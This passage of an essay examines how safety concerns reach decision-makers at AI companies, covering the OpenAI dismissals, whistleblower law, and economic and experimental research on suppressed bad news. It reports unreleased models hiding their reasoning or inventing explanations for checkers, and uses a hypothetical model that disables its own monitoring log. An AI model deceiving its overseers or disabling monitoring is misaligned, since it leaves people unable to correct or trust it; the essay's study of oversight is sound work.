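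Both explanations could be partly true. OpenAI may have started a genuine search for a leak, then judged the three more harshly than it would have judged quieter colleagues. Balesni half hoped that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". To judge this, an outsider would need to know whether other employees who talked to METR in the same way or also used disappearing messages are still at the company.

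OpenAI's best argument is about confidentiality. A model's design is among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and safety researchers need unusually wide access to such secrets. If one of them leaked a design, the company would have a legitimate reason to dismiss that person, regardless of their opinions. Anthropic is similarly protective of model designs. It recently gave METR staff access much like an employee's and told its own staff to share information with them, but it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying, since the authorities had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging its meetings. Disappearing messages are an ordinary privacy precaution, but they would have prevented OpenAI from checking what the researchers had passed on.

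But confidentiality is a poor reason for keeping the details from the researchers, who already know what they told METR. They say they never received a written explanation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, thought that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information these researchers allegedly mishandled was crucial to judging such a drastic step. OpenAI could show its evidence to the board's Safety and Security Committee without publishing it.

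The dismissals may discourage other employees from raising concerns, whatever OpenAI intended. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". No current employee seems to have publicly confirmed such fear, and according to thezvi, people at OpenAI did not comment on the dismissals. They may have kept quiet out of fear, or because they didn't know the facts of a colleague's case and sensibly held back.

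OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking what he described as a harmless brainstorming document. A month later Jan Leike, its head of alignment, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that his team had not received all the computing power it was promised. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for better protection for whistleblowers. Some endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to The New York Times.

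### The Axios report and other testimony

On 24 November Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer trusted their companies to release their newest models safely. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal discussions, some of them outside the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or made up explanations to satisfy the people checking them. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

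Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, though the published summaries of the report give no example of an executive rejecting a particular warning. IBTimes UK notes that Axios included no reply from executives on this point. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Six days later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model. Amodei had probably been planning the delay before the article appeared, although the timing fits the view that Anthropic's leaders listen to staff.

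The report is good evidence that people inside both companies were arguing about whether to continue, which suggests that at least some of them could raise the subject. It is much weaker evidence about whether the argument changes decisions.

Several other people who left AI companies in 2026 had equally varied reasons. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not say what he had seen. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week over a specific business decision, its plans for advertising, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In the autumn Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* counted two departures from Anthropic and three from Google DeepMind among the safety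 staff leaving the large developers. One of them was Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He could hold that view of the technology even if his managers had listened to everything he told them.

Anthropic has a better reputation than OpenAI for taking its employees' worries seriously. Thezvi, who often talks to people at the large AI companies, finds a much greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff. He has also met some who assume things will work out because Anthropic is better run than its rivals. These are one outsider's impressions, and the people who agree to talk to him are not a random sample.

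The witnesses in this autumn's reports aren't a representative sample either. Reporters chose whom to call, and the people who resigned chose to speak. The largest available count is the number of signatures on the open letter about slowing AI development. Wang guessed that she and the 1,385 other signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of the staff of the leading AI companies. But people chose whether to sign, and the letter was about the pace of development, not whether managers listened to their staff. An employee may sign because she feels free to speak, or because she has given up on raising concerns internally.

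A useful survey would randomly select employees from a company's staff list, promise them anonymity, and ask whether they had raised a safety concern in the past year, what happened to it, and whether they had withheld one. The European Code of Practice lists anonymous staff surveys as one example of how a company can show a healthy risk culture. The company could publish the response rate and results without revealing anything about its models.

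### Ways round a sponsor

Suppose that five weeks before a launch, a tester reports that the model turned off its log, and the vice-president sponsoring the launch tells her team lead to drop the matter. The tester has several ways to get the finding past the vice-president, but they become slower and riskier the further she takes it.

An employee with a safety concern could start with a named officer outside the project, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. He can act within days and already understands the subject, but if her complaint concerns a decision he approved, he would be reviewing his own decision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force in 2025, dealt with this by promising a route to the board for reports about the officer's conduct.

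An anonymous line, such as the Integrity Line in the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI published in 2024, protects her better in principle. But perhaps four people know about the nine runs, so if the vice-president hears that somebody has complained about a disabled log, she can probably guess who it was. Anonymity works better for a concern that 300 engineers share than for a test result that one person produced.

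The two companies' policies also differ in what an employee can report. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework invites employees to report possible violations and concerns about how the company implements it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was narrower, with a process for reporting noncompliance. If the vice-president got the model through every required step with a badly weakened summary, the tester could more easily justify a report under OpenAI's wording. However, Anthropic promised in version 2.2 not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

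The next step is the board. Few testers know a director, but California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share such reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This channel would help against a sponsor at the top, such as a chief executive who had promised the launch date. But if a tester files a report five weeks before launch, the quarterly report might not reach the directors until two months after it.

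If none of this works, she can go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. A regulator doesn't depend on the sponsor, but it may have nobody who can read 200 transcripts, and California's law doesn't give the regulator a general power to stop a launch.

Embedded evaluators such as METR's could be faster than any of these, but the October dismissals make raising concerns with them look risky. Korbak was OpenAI's appointed contact for METR and says he lost his job over how he talked to it. A company that wants its staff to use outside evaluators should put in writing what they may share with them. Anthropic has at least published its excluded categories.

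### Who the law protects

SB 53, the EU's whistleblower directive and a proposed federal law in the United States cover different people and different disclosures.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Employees and independent contractors |
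| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | The employer, a national authority or an EU body; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor |
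| Remedy | Court orders and lawyers' fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

California's law is the most relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic because both are based there. The tester is almost certainly a covered employee. An engineer who notices the same behaviour while using the model for ordinary work probably isn't, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. Both laws protect only employees, not independent contractors.

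The tester's disclosure would then have to concern either a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Nine runs with a disabled log would hardly prove such a danger, though she needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists. She could instead show a violation. The act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Her test was not designed for that, so the finding might qualify. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and she needed the 2,000 extra runs to find out whether it does.

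If the company punished her, the law would help her most by shifting the burden of proof. She would have to show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. If a court applied this test to the October dismissals, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private. But the researchers would first have to show that their internal warnings about monitoring described a specific and substantial danger, and they might fail at that step. Their conversations with METR or an outside researcher would not help them, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to either.

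The European rules are broader. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office runs a tool for anonymous reports. Because the act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, an employee could argue that a careless assessment is itself a breach. She can go public and keep her protection if official channels have failed to act in time, or if she has reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that it had other grounds for its actions. But she would have to enforce these rights under the law of a member state, so they are much more useful to an employee in Dublin than to one in San Francisco.

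Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. It will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill would cover contractors and explicitly protect disclosures to Congress. Naming Congress would be useful because Rep. Casar responded to the Axios report by calling for the public to hear directly from the employees, and an employee who spoke to Congress in response couldn't be certain that it counts as "a federal authority" under California's law.

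Anthropic's leaked draft of a different federal bill could instead leave employees with fewer violations to report. According to Wiblin, it would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations.

### Lawful decisions that staff think are dangerous

Much of what worried this autumn's witnesses is legal, such as releasing models quickly and repairing them later, employing no one from aviation or nuclear power, and training a model whose reasoning is hard to read. Robinson could have sent his complaint to the attorney general, but he would have struggled to name a violation or a specific danger. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring had a more concrete concern, and might have qualified for protection if they could show how large the danger was.

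The American bill would narrow this gap by protecting people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. It still wouldn't protect employees who report a danger they can't yet specify. Early warnings about AI models tend to be this vague, like the GPT-4o testers' feeling that something was slightly off.

There are decent reasons to limit which disclosures the law protects. If it protected every disclosure by anyone who thought a model was dangerous, a company could hardly keep a design secret, and some people would use safety as an excuse for an ordinary leak. A law could avoid much of that by widening protection only for disclosures to people bound to keep secrets, such as a regulator or an accredited evaluator. The tester could then show METR her nine runs without first proving that the problem they revealed might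 kill 50 people.

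## Theory: why backing from above can distort a warning

A tester's warning can weaken on its way to the top even if she has a patient manager, full legal protection and a sponsor who has never threatened anyone. Economists who study organisations have several explanations, none of which requires anyone to behave badly. They model a firm as two or three self-interested people and work out what those people would do. Their theories are not about AI or safety, so they apply to the tester only by analogy. The figures in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

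### Reporting what the boss already believes

Nobody can measure a tester's work by counting the problems she finds, because a safe AI model has few to find. Her supervisor has to judge it subjectively. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that subjective evaluation gives employees a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion.

Suppose the company wants the tester to work hard and rewards her for good reports. Her supervisor doesn't know the truth about the AI model either, so he compares her report with what he has seen. This is a sensible check, since a careful report should usually fit his impressions better than a careless one. But if she can guess what he thinks, she can also get a good rating by shading her report towards his view, and a bigger reward gives her more reason to do so.

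The tester doesn't have to lie, because the nine runs with a disabled log are compatible with a true rate as low as 2 per cent. If the sponsor has spent months telling everyone that this is the company's best-behaved model yet, the tester can write "perhaps 2 per cent" and stay within her data. The sponsor then becomes more confident without having learned anything. The same incentive would produce exaggerated warnings for a supervisor who was convinced the model was dangerous.

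Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make a worker both put in the effort and report truthfully. Writing such a contract for a safety tester would be hard, but a company could approximate one by having another team repeat some of her tests and rating her on whether the results hold up. The incentive to conform also depends on her knowing what her supervisor thinks, and a sponsor's opinion is hard to hide when the job includes promoting the project.

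*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that advice can be slanted even when adviser and boss want nearly the same thing. In its model, the adviser knows how good each option is, and the boss can reject all of them. The adviser therefore leans towards options that look better to the boss, even when another option would be better for both. A team lead might think that the log problem calls for a two-week delay, but recommend a quick software fix because she expects the executive to refuse the delay and launch with no changes.

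### The right to decide and the facts

The executive who approves a launch may have little control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its theory, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. At first neither knows which projects are good. Each can put effort into finding out, and learns either everything or nothing.

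If the boss learns the facts, she picks her own favourite project. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because she expects to gain from it and might choose something worse on her own. Her expected gain is E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B, minus the cost of her effort. B is the value to her of her favourite project, E is the chance that she learns the facts, e is the chance that the subordinate does, and a is the average share of B she gets from his favourite.

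Suppose an executive learns the facts for 30 per cent of proposed launches and the sponsor learns them for 90 per cent. The executive then makes the real choice 30 per cent of the time. The sponsor makes it 63 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9), and in the remaining 7 per cent neither knows enough to go ahead. The sponsor therefore chooses about two-thirds of the launches that go ahead, although the executive signs off on all of them.

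Overload and urgency both increase the subordinate's real authority. An executive with 20 projects learns less about each one. If a product will soon be obsolete, as with an AI model that competitors may overtake within months, each week she spends investigating costs a larger share of its profits. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a subordinate whose project doesn't suit the boss may want to propose it late, when she has less time to check it. She might then grow suspicious of late proposals, though they did not work this out formally.

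The subordinate also decides whether to help the boss investigate. In the theory, he helps only if the share of his benefit that he would keep under her choice is larger than his own chance of learning the facts. A sponsor who would keep half his benefit and who learns the facts 90 per cent of the time is therefore better off not helping. He can withhold help without hiding a finding, by leaving the executive to work out which of 40 test results to read.

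Some firms let the subordinate start without approval. The boss can stop him later, but stopping him does some harm, so she overrules him only when letting him continue would do more. OpenAI's board is in a similar position when it reviews a launch that leadership has already approved.

The main theory assumes that each person's favourite project does the other at least some good, which fits AI safety badly. Under that assumption, approving a project without knowing much about it never leads to disaster. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a project that would harm the boss. She can then withhold approval until the subordinate gives her evidence that the proposal isn't that project, so her formal authority gives her some control even when she knows very little. But this works only if she can verify the evidence, and a safety team's conclusion that the log problem is "probably an artefact"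 is hard to verify.

### Adding a second reviewer

An obvious remedy is to require another person's approval. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes when they sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared simple hierarchies, in which every reviewer must approve a project, with polyarchies, in which one reviewer's approval is enough.

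Suppose each reviewer passes an unsafe AI model with probability 0.3 and a sound one with probability 0.9. If two reviewers judge independently and both must approve, an unsafe model passes 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of the time and a sound one 81 per cent of the time. Now suppose the second reviewer knows what the sponsor wants and copies the first reviewer's verdict half the time. An unsafe model then passes 19.5 per cent of the time and a sound one 85.5 per cent, halfway between the results for two independent reviewers and those for one reviewer alone.

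| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Unsafe models that pass | Sound models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 90% |
| Two must approve, judging independently | 9% | 81% |
| Two must approve, the second copies half the time | 19.5% | 85.5% |
| Two must approve, the second always copies | 30% | 90% |
| Either can approve, judging independently | 51% | 99% |

A second reviewer who always copies the first adds no further check. The figures would be the same if the second reviewer approved everything, because the first has already stopped every model the second would have rejected. The last row also applies to a sponsor who needs only one reviewer's approval and can take a model to a second reviewer after the first rejects it.

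An independent second reviewer stops some sound models as well as unsafe ones. If ten of every 100 models are unsafe, a single reviewer passes three unsafe models and 81 sound ones. Adding the second reviewer stops about two more unsafe models and about eight more sound ones. On these figures, the second review is worth having if releasing an unsafe model is more than about four times as bad as stopping a sound one. That is clearly the case for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but it may not be for one that is occasionally rude. A company can also reduce the harm of stopping sound models by treating a rejection as a request for more tests, so that a sound model launches two weeks late instead of not at all.

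Two reviewers can make the same mistake even if neither gives in to pressure. If both read a slide on which "disabled monitoring" has become "changed logging settings", their judgments aren't independent, however honest they are, because both rest on the same softened evidence. The second reviewer needs to see the transcripts, or at least choose which ones to read.

The example also leaves out the cost of the reviews and assumes that reviewers work equally hard however many there are. In practice, someone who knows that another person will check the model may check it less carefully. For both reasons, more reviewers are not always better, even when they are all independent. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later included the cost of evaluation and worked out the best size for a committee and how much agreement to require.

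### Why firms make staff report through their manager

If information gets lost on its way up, a company could encourage the tester to report directly to top executives. Many firms discourage this, and Friebel and Raith (2001), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, offer a reason other than saving executives' time. A manager whose staff can go over his head may fear that they will show him up, and may protect himself by hiring weaker people or failing to train them.

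The theory has a top boss, a manager and a worker. The manager turns out to be good or bad at his job, then recruits the worker. A good worker under a bad manager can try to prove to the boss that she is the better of the two, and the chance that her message gets through depends on how open the firm is. The boss also sees how well the unit performs, and can then keep the manager, replace him with an outsider or promote the worker.

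A more open channel exposes more bad managers, but they can anticipate this. Suppose a bad manager's unit succeeds 40 per cent of the time with a good worker and 20 per cent with a bad one. The good worker improves the unit's results, which helps him keep his job, but she can also expose him. If her message would get through more than half the time, the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit of better results, and he is safer with the bad worker.

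The best policy can be a closed channel, an open one or something in between. Friebel and Raith show that complete closure beats complete openness if the boss has no control over whom the manager hires, the future matters no more than the present, and openness has no benefit except exposing bad managers. But with a closed channel, the boss loses information and may keep a bad manager who has a better replacement working under him.

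The third condition does not hold for safety warnings. A warning that an AI model disables its own log is valuable whether or not anyone's manager is competent, and in the theory the best degree of openness rises with this kind of benefit. The theory therefore supports caution about channels through which staff criticise their managers, but gives much less reason to make a tester send a finding about a product through her team lead.

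The two kinds of message can overlap, because a serious finding that a manager failed to pass on makes him look bad. For the same reason, a sponsor who hires the testers might prefer incurious ones. The theory also suggests a remedy for this, since a firm can allow more openness if it has more control over whom the manager hires. If the head of safety chose the testers, the firm could open a direct line to the top with less risk that the sponsor would protect himself by hiring incurious ones.

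Friebel and Raith support their account mainly with remarks from management books and the rarity of "upward appraisals", in which staff rate their managers. Only 9 per cent of 305 firms in a 1997 survey used them. This rarity is consistent with managers fearing their subordinates, but it doesn't show that the fear is why firms restrict communication. The theory fits best where people build their careers inside one firm and pay rises steeply with promotion. AI researchers can often move to a competitor, so their managers probably have less to fear from losing a post.

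### A warning that four people pass on

Some arithmetic illustrates the case for a direct line. Suppose that a concern must go through four people in turn and that each passes it on with probability 0.8. Although each person is fairly reliable, the concern reaches the top only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). If there is also a direct line that works half the time, independently of the chain, the concern fails to arrive only when both routes fail. That happens about 30 per cent of the time, so the concern gets through about 70 per cent of the time.

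This mediocre direct line helps more than making all four people considerably more reliable. If each of them passed on the concern with probability 0.9 instead, it would arrive 66 per cent of the time. The direct line is even more useful for a concern that a sponsor would dislike. If that dislike reduced each person's probability of passing it on to 0.5, the concern would arrive only 6 per cent of the time through the chain alone, but 53 per cent of the time with the direct line added.

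As with the second reviewer, the benefit of the direct line depends on its independence. It may add almost nothing to the 41 per cent if it leads to a friend of the sponsor, or if the tester is afraid to use it in the same cases where her team lead is afraid to speak. A legal right to report anonymously, such as California's, helps to the extent that it makes the second route fail for different reasons from the first.

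The four people also do useful work, because some concerns are mistaken and a good team lead catches those. A direct line to the executive bypasses that check. If she receives 50 concerns a week, she is overloaded and likely to let her subordinates decide which ones matter.

### The case for sponsors

A company could limit a sponsor's influence by having several sceptical reviewers assess every project, but it would lose some good projects. Donald Schön, an American writer on innovation, argued in 1963 that a radical new idea will fail unless it has a champion, someone willing to risk his own standing for it. A new idea upsets existing plans and starts with little evidence, so a fair-minded committee can always find a reason to wait.

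Aghion and Tirole's theory supports the use of sponsors for a related reason. A subordinate's reward for extra effort is proportional to 1 − E, the chance that his boss will not learn enough to overrule him. If the boss went from knowing the facts 30 per cent of the time to 80 per cent, this reward would fall from 0.7 to 0.2 of the subordinate's private benefit, and he would do much less work on the project. They also find that a firm does best when its boss has somewhat too much to supervise, because her staff can then trust her not to interfere.

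This argument is about exploring projects whose merits nobody yet knows. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with monitoring for conduct already known to be wrong, such as embezzlement, where closer checking makes people behave better. An executive who redesigns a sponsor's product every week may well discourage him, but checking that he sent it for its safety review is unlikely to discourage anything useful.

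Safety work needs champions too. A new way of monitoring AI models uses computing power, slows down a product and may not work. Schön's argument implies that such a method will lose out to more established spending unless someone important backs it.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that two partisans on opposite sides may find out more than one neutral investigator. This challenges the usual answer to a partisan sponsor, which is a neutral review body. Their reasoning, set out clearly in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), depends on how an organisation can reward people for investigating. It often can't verify how hard an investigator searched or how good her evidence was, but it can see what decision followed.

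A company might plan a limited launch and ask one person to look for reasons to widen it and reasons to cancel it. The limited launch goes ahead if she finds nothing, or if she finds strong reasons on both sides that offset each other. Paying her when the plan stays the same would reward her for doing nothing. Paying her when it changes would encourage her to stop looking after her first discovery, since a second one on the other side could lose her the reward. With two people, the company can reward one for a wider launch and the other for a cancellation, so both have a reason to keep looking. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) adds that partisans cost less to hire for this than impartial experts.

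Tirole (1993) had earlier used the idea in *The Internal Organization of Government* to explain why governments have ministries with conflicting aims. A spending ministry argues for its programmes, the finance ministry argues against the cost, and the cabinet learns more than it would from either ministry alone.

Advocates with opposing interests are particularly useful to a naive decision-maker. Beniers and colleagues summarise earlier work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which interested parties can conceal information but can't falsify it. A sophisticated decision-maker treats silence as a bad sign, so if a sponsor's presentation leaves out the monitoring results, she assumes they were poor. A naive one learns only what he is told, so he benefits from hearing from someone who wants him to know what the sponsor left out.

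The order in which the advocates work also matters. If the sponsor finds strong evidence early, the most the critic can achieve is a return to the original plan rather than a cancellation, and she may give up unless the company also rewards that outcome. Beniers and colleagues suggest that one side should search first and the other second, with the second side's reward depending on what the first has found. This slows the decision or, if time is short, reduces how much each side can find out. At an AI company with a fixed launch date, the critic would probably go second and have less time to search.

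### If safety has no sponsor of equal rank

Most of the benefit disappears if only one side has an advocate. The sponsor can earn a promotion by finding reasons to launch, while a tester who finds a reason to wait may gain nothing and lose her managers' goodwill. The review body then receives a well-researched case for launching and a thin case against it, so it can weigh the evidence fairly and still make the wrong decision. An executive could discount what the sponsor tells her, but she would have to guess by how much.

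An advocate for safety needs enough standing to get the evidence, such as the 2,000 extra runs. She also has to be in the meeting, and her sponsor can't be the person who decides her bonus. She doesn't necessarily need a veto. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than an advocate because he shares the final decision, but that makes him a judge, who is supposed to weigh the case for launching as well. The theory allows for someone below him whose whole job is to argue for waiting.

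The advocate for safety might not always need rank equal to the sponsor's. Tirole describes public enterprises that answer to a lenient spending ministry until they run a large deficit, when a stricter finance ministry takes over. The threat of stricter oversight encourages the enterprises to avoid large deficits. An AI company could similarly let the sponsor run a project until a test result crosses an agreed line, then hand control to the head of safety. The sponsor would have a strong reason to keep results from crossing the line, but also a reason to interfere with the test.

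Having a powerful advocate on each side would create other problems. In Beniers and colleagues' theory, nobody can forge or conceal evidence, but a real advocate who gains from delays could present nine ambiguous runs as proof of deception. Her staff would know what she wanted to hear, so Prendergast's argument would apply to them as much as to the sponsor's staff. Engineers who saw testers as opponents might also tell them less. Giving both advocates the same 200 transcripts would at least make it harder for either to exaggerate their contents.

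## Experiments and surveys on bad news about backed projects

Economic theory explains why a tester might soften a warning about her sponsor's AI model, but it can't show how often testers do so. Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for this kind of behaviour in experiments with invented projects and surveys of people who worked on real ones. Most of the projects were software systems or new products, and the bad news was usually about cost, delay or poor sales. None of the studies described here took place at an AI company.

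A failing project can continue because staff hide bad news from the boss (the mum effect) or because the boss hears it and discounts it (the deaf effect). Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, treat both as causes of escalation of commitment, in which an organisation keeps backing a failing course of action. The two effects look the same to an outsider but need different remedies. A direct line from a tester to the chief executive helps if the tester's team lead is withholding the finding, but not if the chief executive has already read and discounted it.

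### Who speaks up

In a typical experiment on the mum effect, people read a page about a troubled software project, imagine that they work on it, and rate how likely they would be to tell the boss. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage would follow if nobody spoke up and how much wrongdoing the person had seen. They found some differences between reporting inside and outside the organisation. According to Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, their model explained 24 per cent of the variation in willingness to report.

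These experiments are based on a simple account of whistleblowing. Someone who notices a problem decides whether anyone ought to report it, then whether reporting it is her responsibility, and finally whether she is willing to do it. A finding that fits no specialist's subject can go unreported because of the second step.

Park's thesis includes an early version of an experiment that he published with Im and Keil in 2008. The 159 participants were undergraduates with an average of 2.6 years' work experience. Each imagined finding serious defects in one of the two main parts of a software system. In half the versions, an outside supplier had built the faulty part and would take the blame for any delay, while in the other half the student was responsible for that part. Delivery was due in either one month or twelve.

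Students were more willing to report the problem to the boss when they could blame the supplier. The direct effect was small, with a standardised coefficient of 0.16. Blaming the supplier also strengthened their sense that someone ought to report the problem, which adds an indirect effect of about 0.10 when the coefficients along that path are multiplied. By this logic, the tester should find it fairly easy to report the log problem, because she didn't build the model. Reporting it would be harder for the engineer who designed the training that caused it and for the manager who approved that training. A warning could therefore stall when it reaches someone who shares the blame.

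More surprisingly, students with one month left before the deadline felt more strongly than those with twelve that someone ought to report the defects, and that it was their job to do so. The deadline had no significant direct effect on their willingness to report, but it had a positive indirect effect of about 0.12. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2026, when two employees complained about monitoring while the company was hurrying to release its models.

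But the students could help their boss meet the delivery date by reporting the defects early, since keeping quiet would have made the delivery late. The tester's situation is different, because reporting a safety finding usually threatens the launch date and keeping quiet protects the launch.

### Danger to the public, and bosses who punish bad news

Another of Park's experiments is closer to AI safety because the harm falls on outsiders. Participants imagined finding a serious bug in new software. In one version, the bug could give a lethal dose of radiation to one in a billion patients. In another, it could bankrupt 99 per cent of an investment firm's clients. In the investment version, the software was also a week from release, the boss disliked hearing about bugs, and the company had fired people for reporting them. If the participant stayed silent, nobody else would ever know.

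Participants' willingness to report the bug correlated more strongly with the harm they expected the public to suffer (0.57) than with their scores on a questionnaire about their own morality (0.24). This suggests that the scale of the danger matters more than the reporter's character. However, the experiment contrasted almost no danger with near-certain ruin, which made the scale of the danger hard to ignore. The tester, by contrast, has nine odd runs out of 200 and doesn't know what harm they could lead to.

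A third experiment, by Park and Keil, varied the organisation participants read about. Some read about a company that centralised decisions and had no formal channel for criticism from below, some about managers who reacted badly to dissent, and some about top managers who differed from the staff in sex, race, ethnicity and age. All three features contributed to what the researchers call a climate of silence, and made people less willing to report bad news. Sponsors can do little about the makeup of top management, but they can choose how they react to dissent, and other staff notice how they react.

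All of these experiments measured intentions. In the experiment with the supplier, the average answer to whether the student would report the problem immediately was 5.3 on a scale of 1 to 7, even though the story warned that anyone responsible for a delay could lose their job. The students risked nothing by saying they would report it, so the averages are probably too high. The comparisons between versions are more believable, because any exaggeration should inflate the answers to every version.

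### Who gets heard

Cuellar, Keil and Johnson published a study in 2006 of the deaf effect, in which decision-makers disregard bad news about a project. A doctoral thesis, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), covers three laboratory experiments and a case study. Decision-makers tended to dismiss a warning as irrelevant when they didn't find the messenger credible and thought the project was unlikely to fail. They were more dismissive in a highly political atmosphere, or when they overestimated their control over events (the illusion of control). Whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job also affected their response.

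These conditions could easily occur together at an AI company. A chief executive who has heard for months that a model is the safest yet will think the risk is low. If a junior tester he has never met then warns him about the model, he has two reasons to ignore the warning.

An executive can be right to discount a warning. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a serious problem. A warning from a tester whose alarms are nine times as likely when there is a problem as when there isn't should raise that estimate to about 32 per cent. A warning from a tester whose alarms are only twice as likely should raise it to under 10 per cent. An executive who reacts more strongly to the first tester is reasoning correctly, provided he is right about their records. But he may be judging credibility by seniority, or by how confidently someone speaks in meetings. A company could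 record which earlier findings proved correct, so that executives can judge testers by their accuracy instead.

HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, failed at launch even though some senior officials had heard about its problems months earlier. Congress, meanwhile, was apparently still getting good news. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, collects press accounts of what happened. Outside consultants warned of many of the problems in a report in late March 2013, and some senior White House officials heard about the report in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was told as late as September that the project was on track. The site opened on 1 October and barely worked.

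### Staying with an earlier decision

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment is the best-known on escalation of commitment. As Keil, Mann and Rai describe it, participants role-played dividing money between two divisions of an imaginary company. They gave the most to the previously funded division when they were personally responsible for the earlier investment. Staw explained this as self-justification, with people investing more to prove to themselves and others that they were right the first time.

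Two later teams tried to create very similar conditions and found no escalation. A rival explanation comes from prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices. Someone who faces a certain loss will often risk a larger one for a chance to break even, whoever made the original decision. A company can fix the problem by handing the project to someone else if self-justification is the cause, but if the cause is that people hate accepting a loss, the new person may see the same loss and gamble too.

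Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, reports that Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles pooled the results of many studies in a 2012 meta-analysis and found support for a large role for self-justification. They also found that undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals escalated their commitment to much the same extent. This partly answers the usual complaint about experiments on students, though professionals' careers don't depend on their answers in a study.

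Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the idea on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. Each imagined running a division that had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a customer who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 per cent chance of recovering everything. Continuing would lose $80,000 on average, compared with $60,000 for stopping.

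Half the employees read that they had authorised the spending, and half that their predecessor had. The results gave "conditional support" to having different people make the first decision and the later one. The researchers also tested whether reassuring managers that the original decision was sensible at the time would help, but the results did not support this. Companies should probably not rely on such reassurance to make sponsors more open to bad news.

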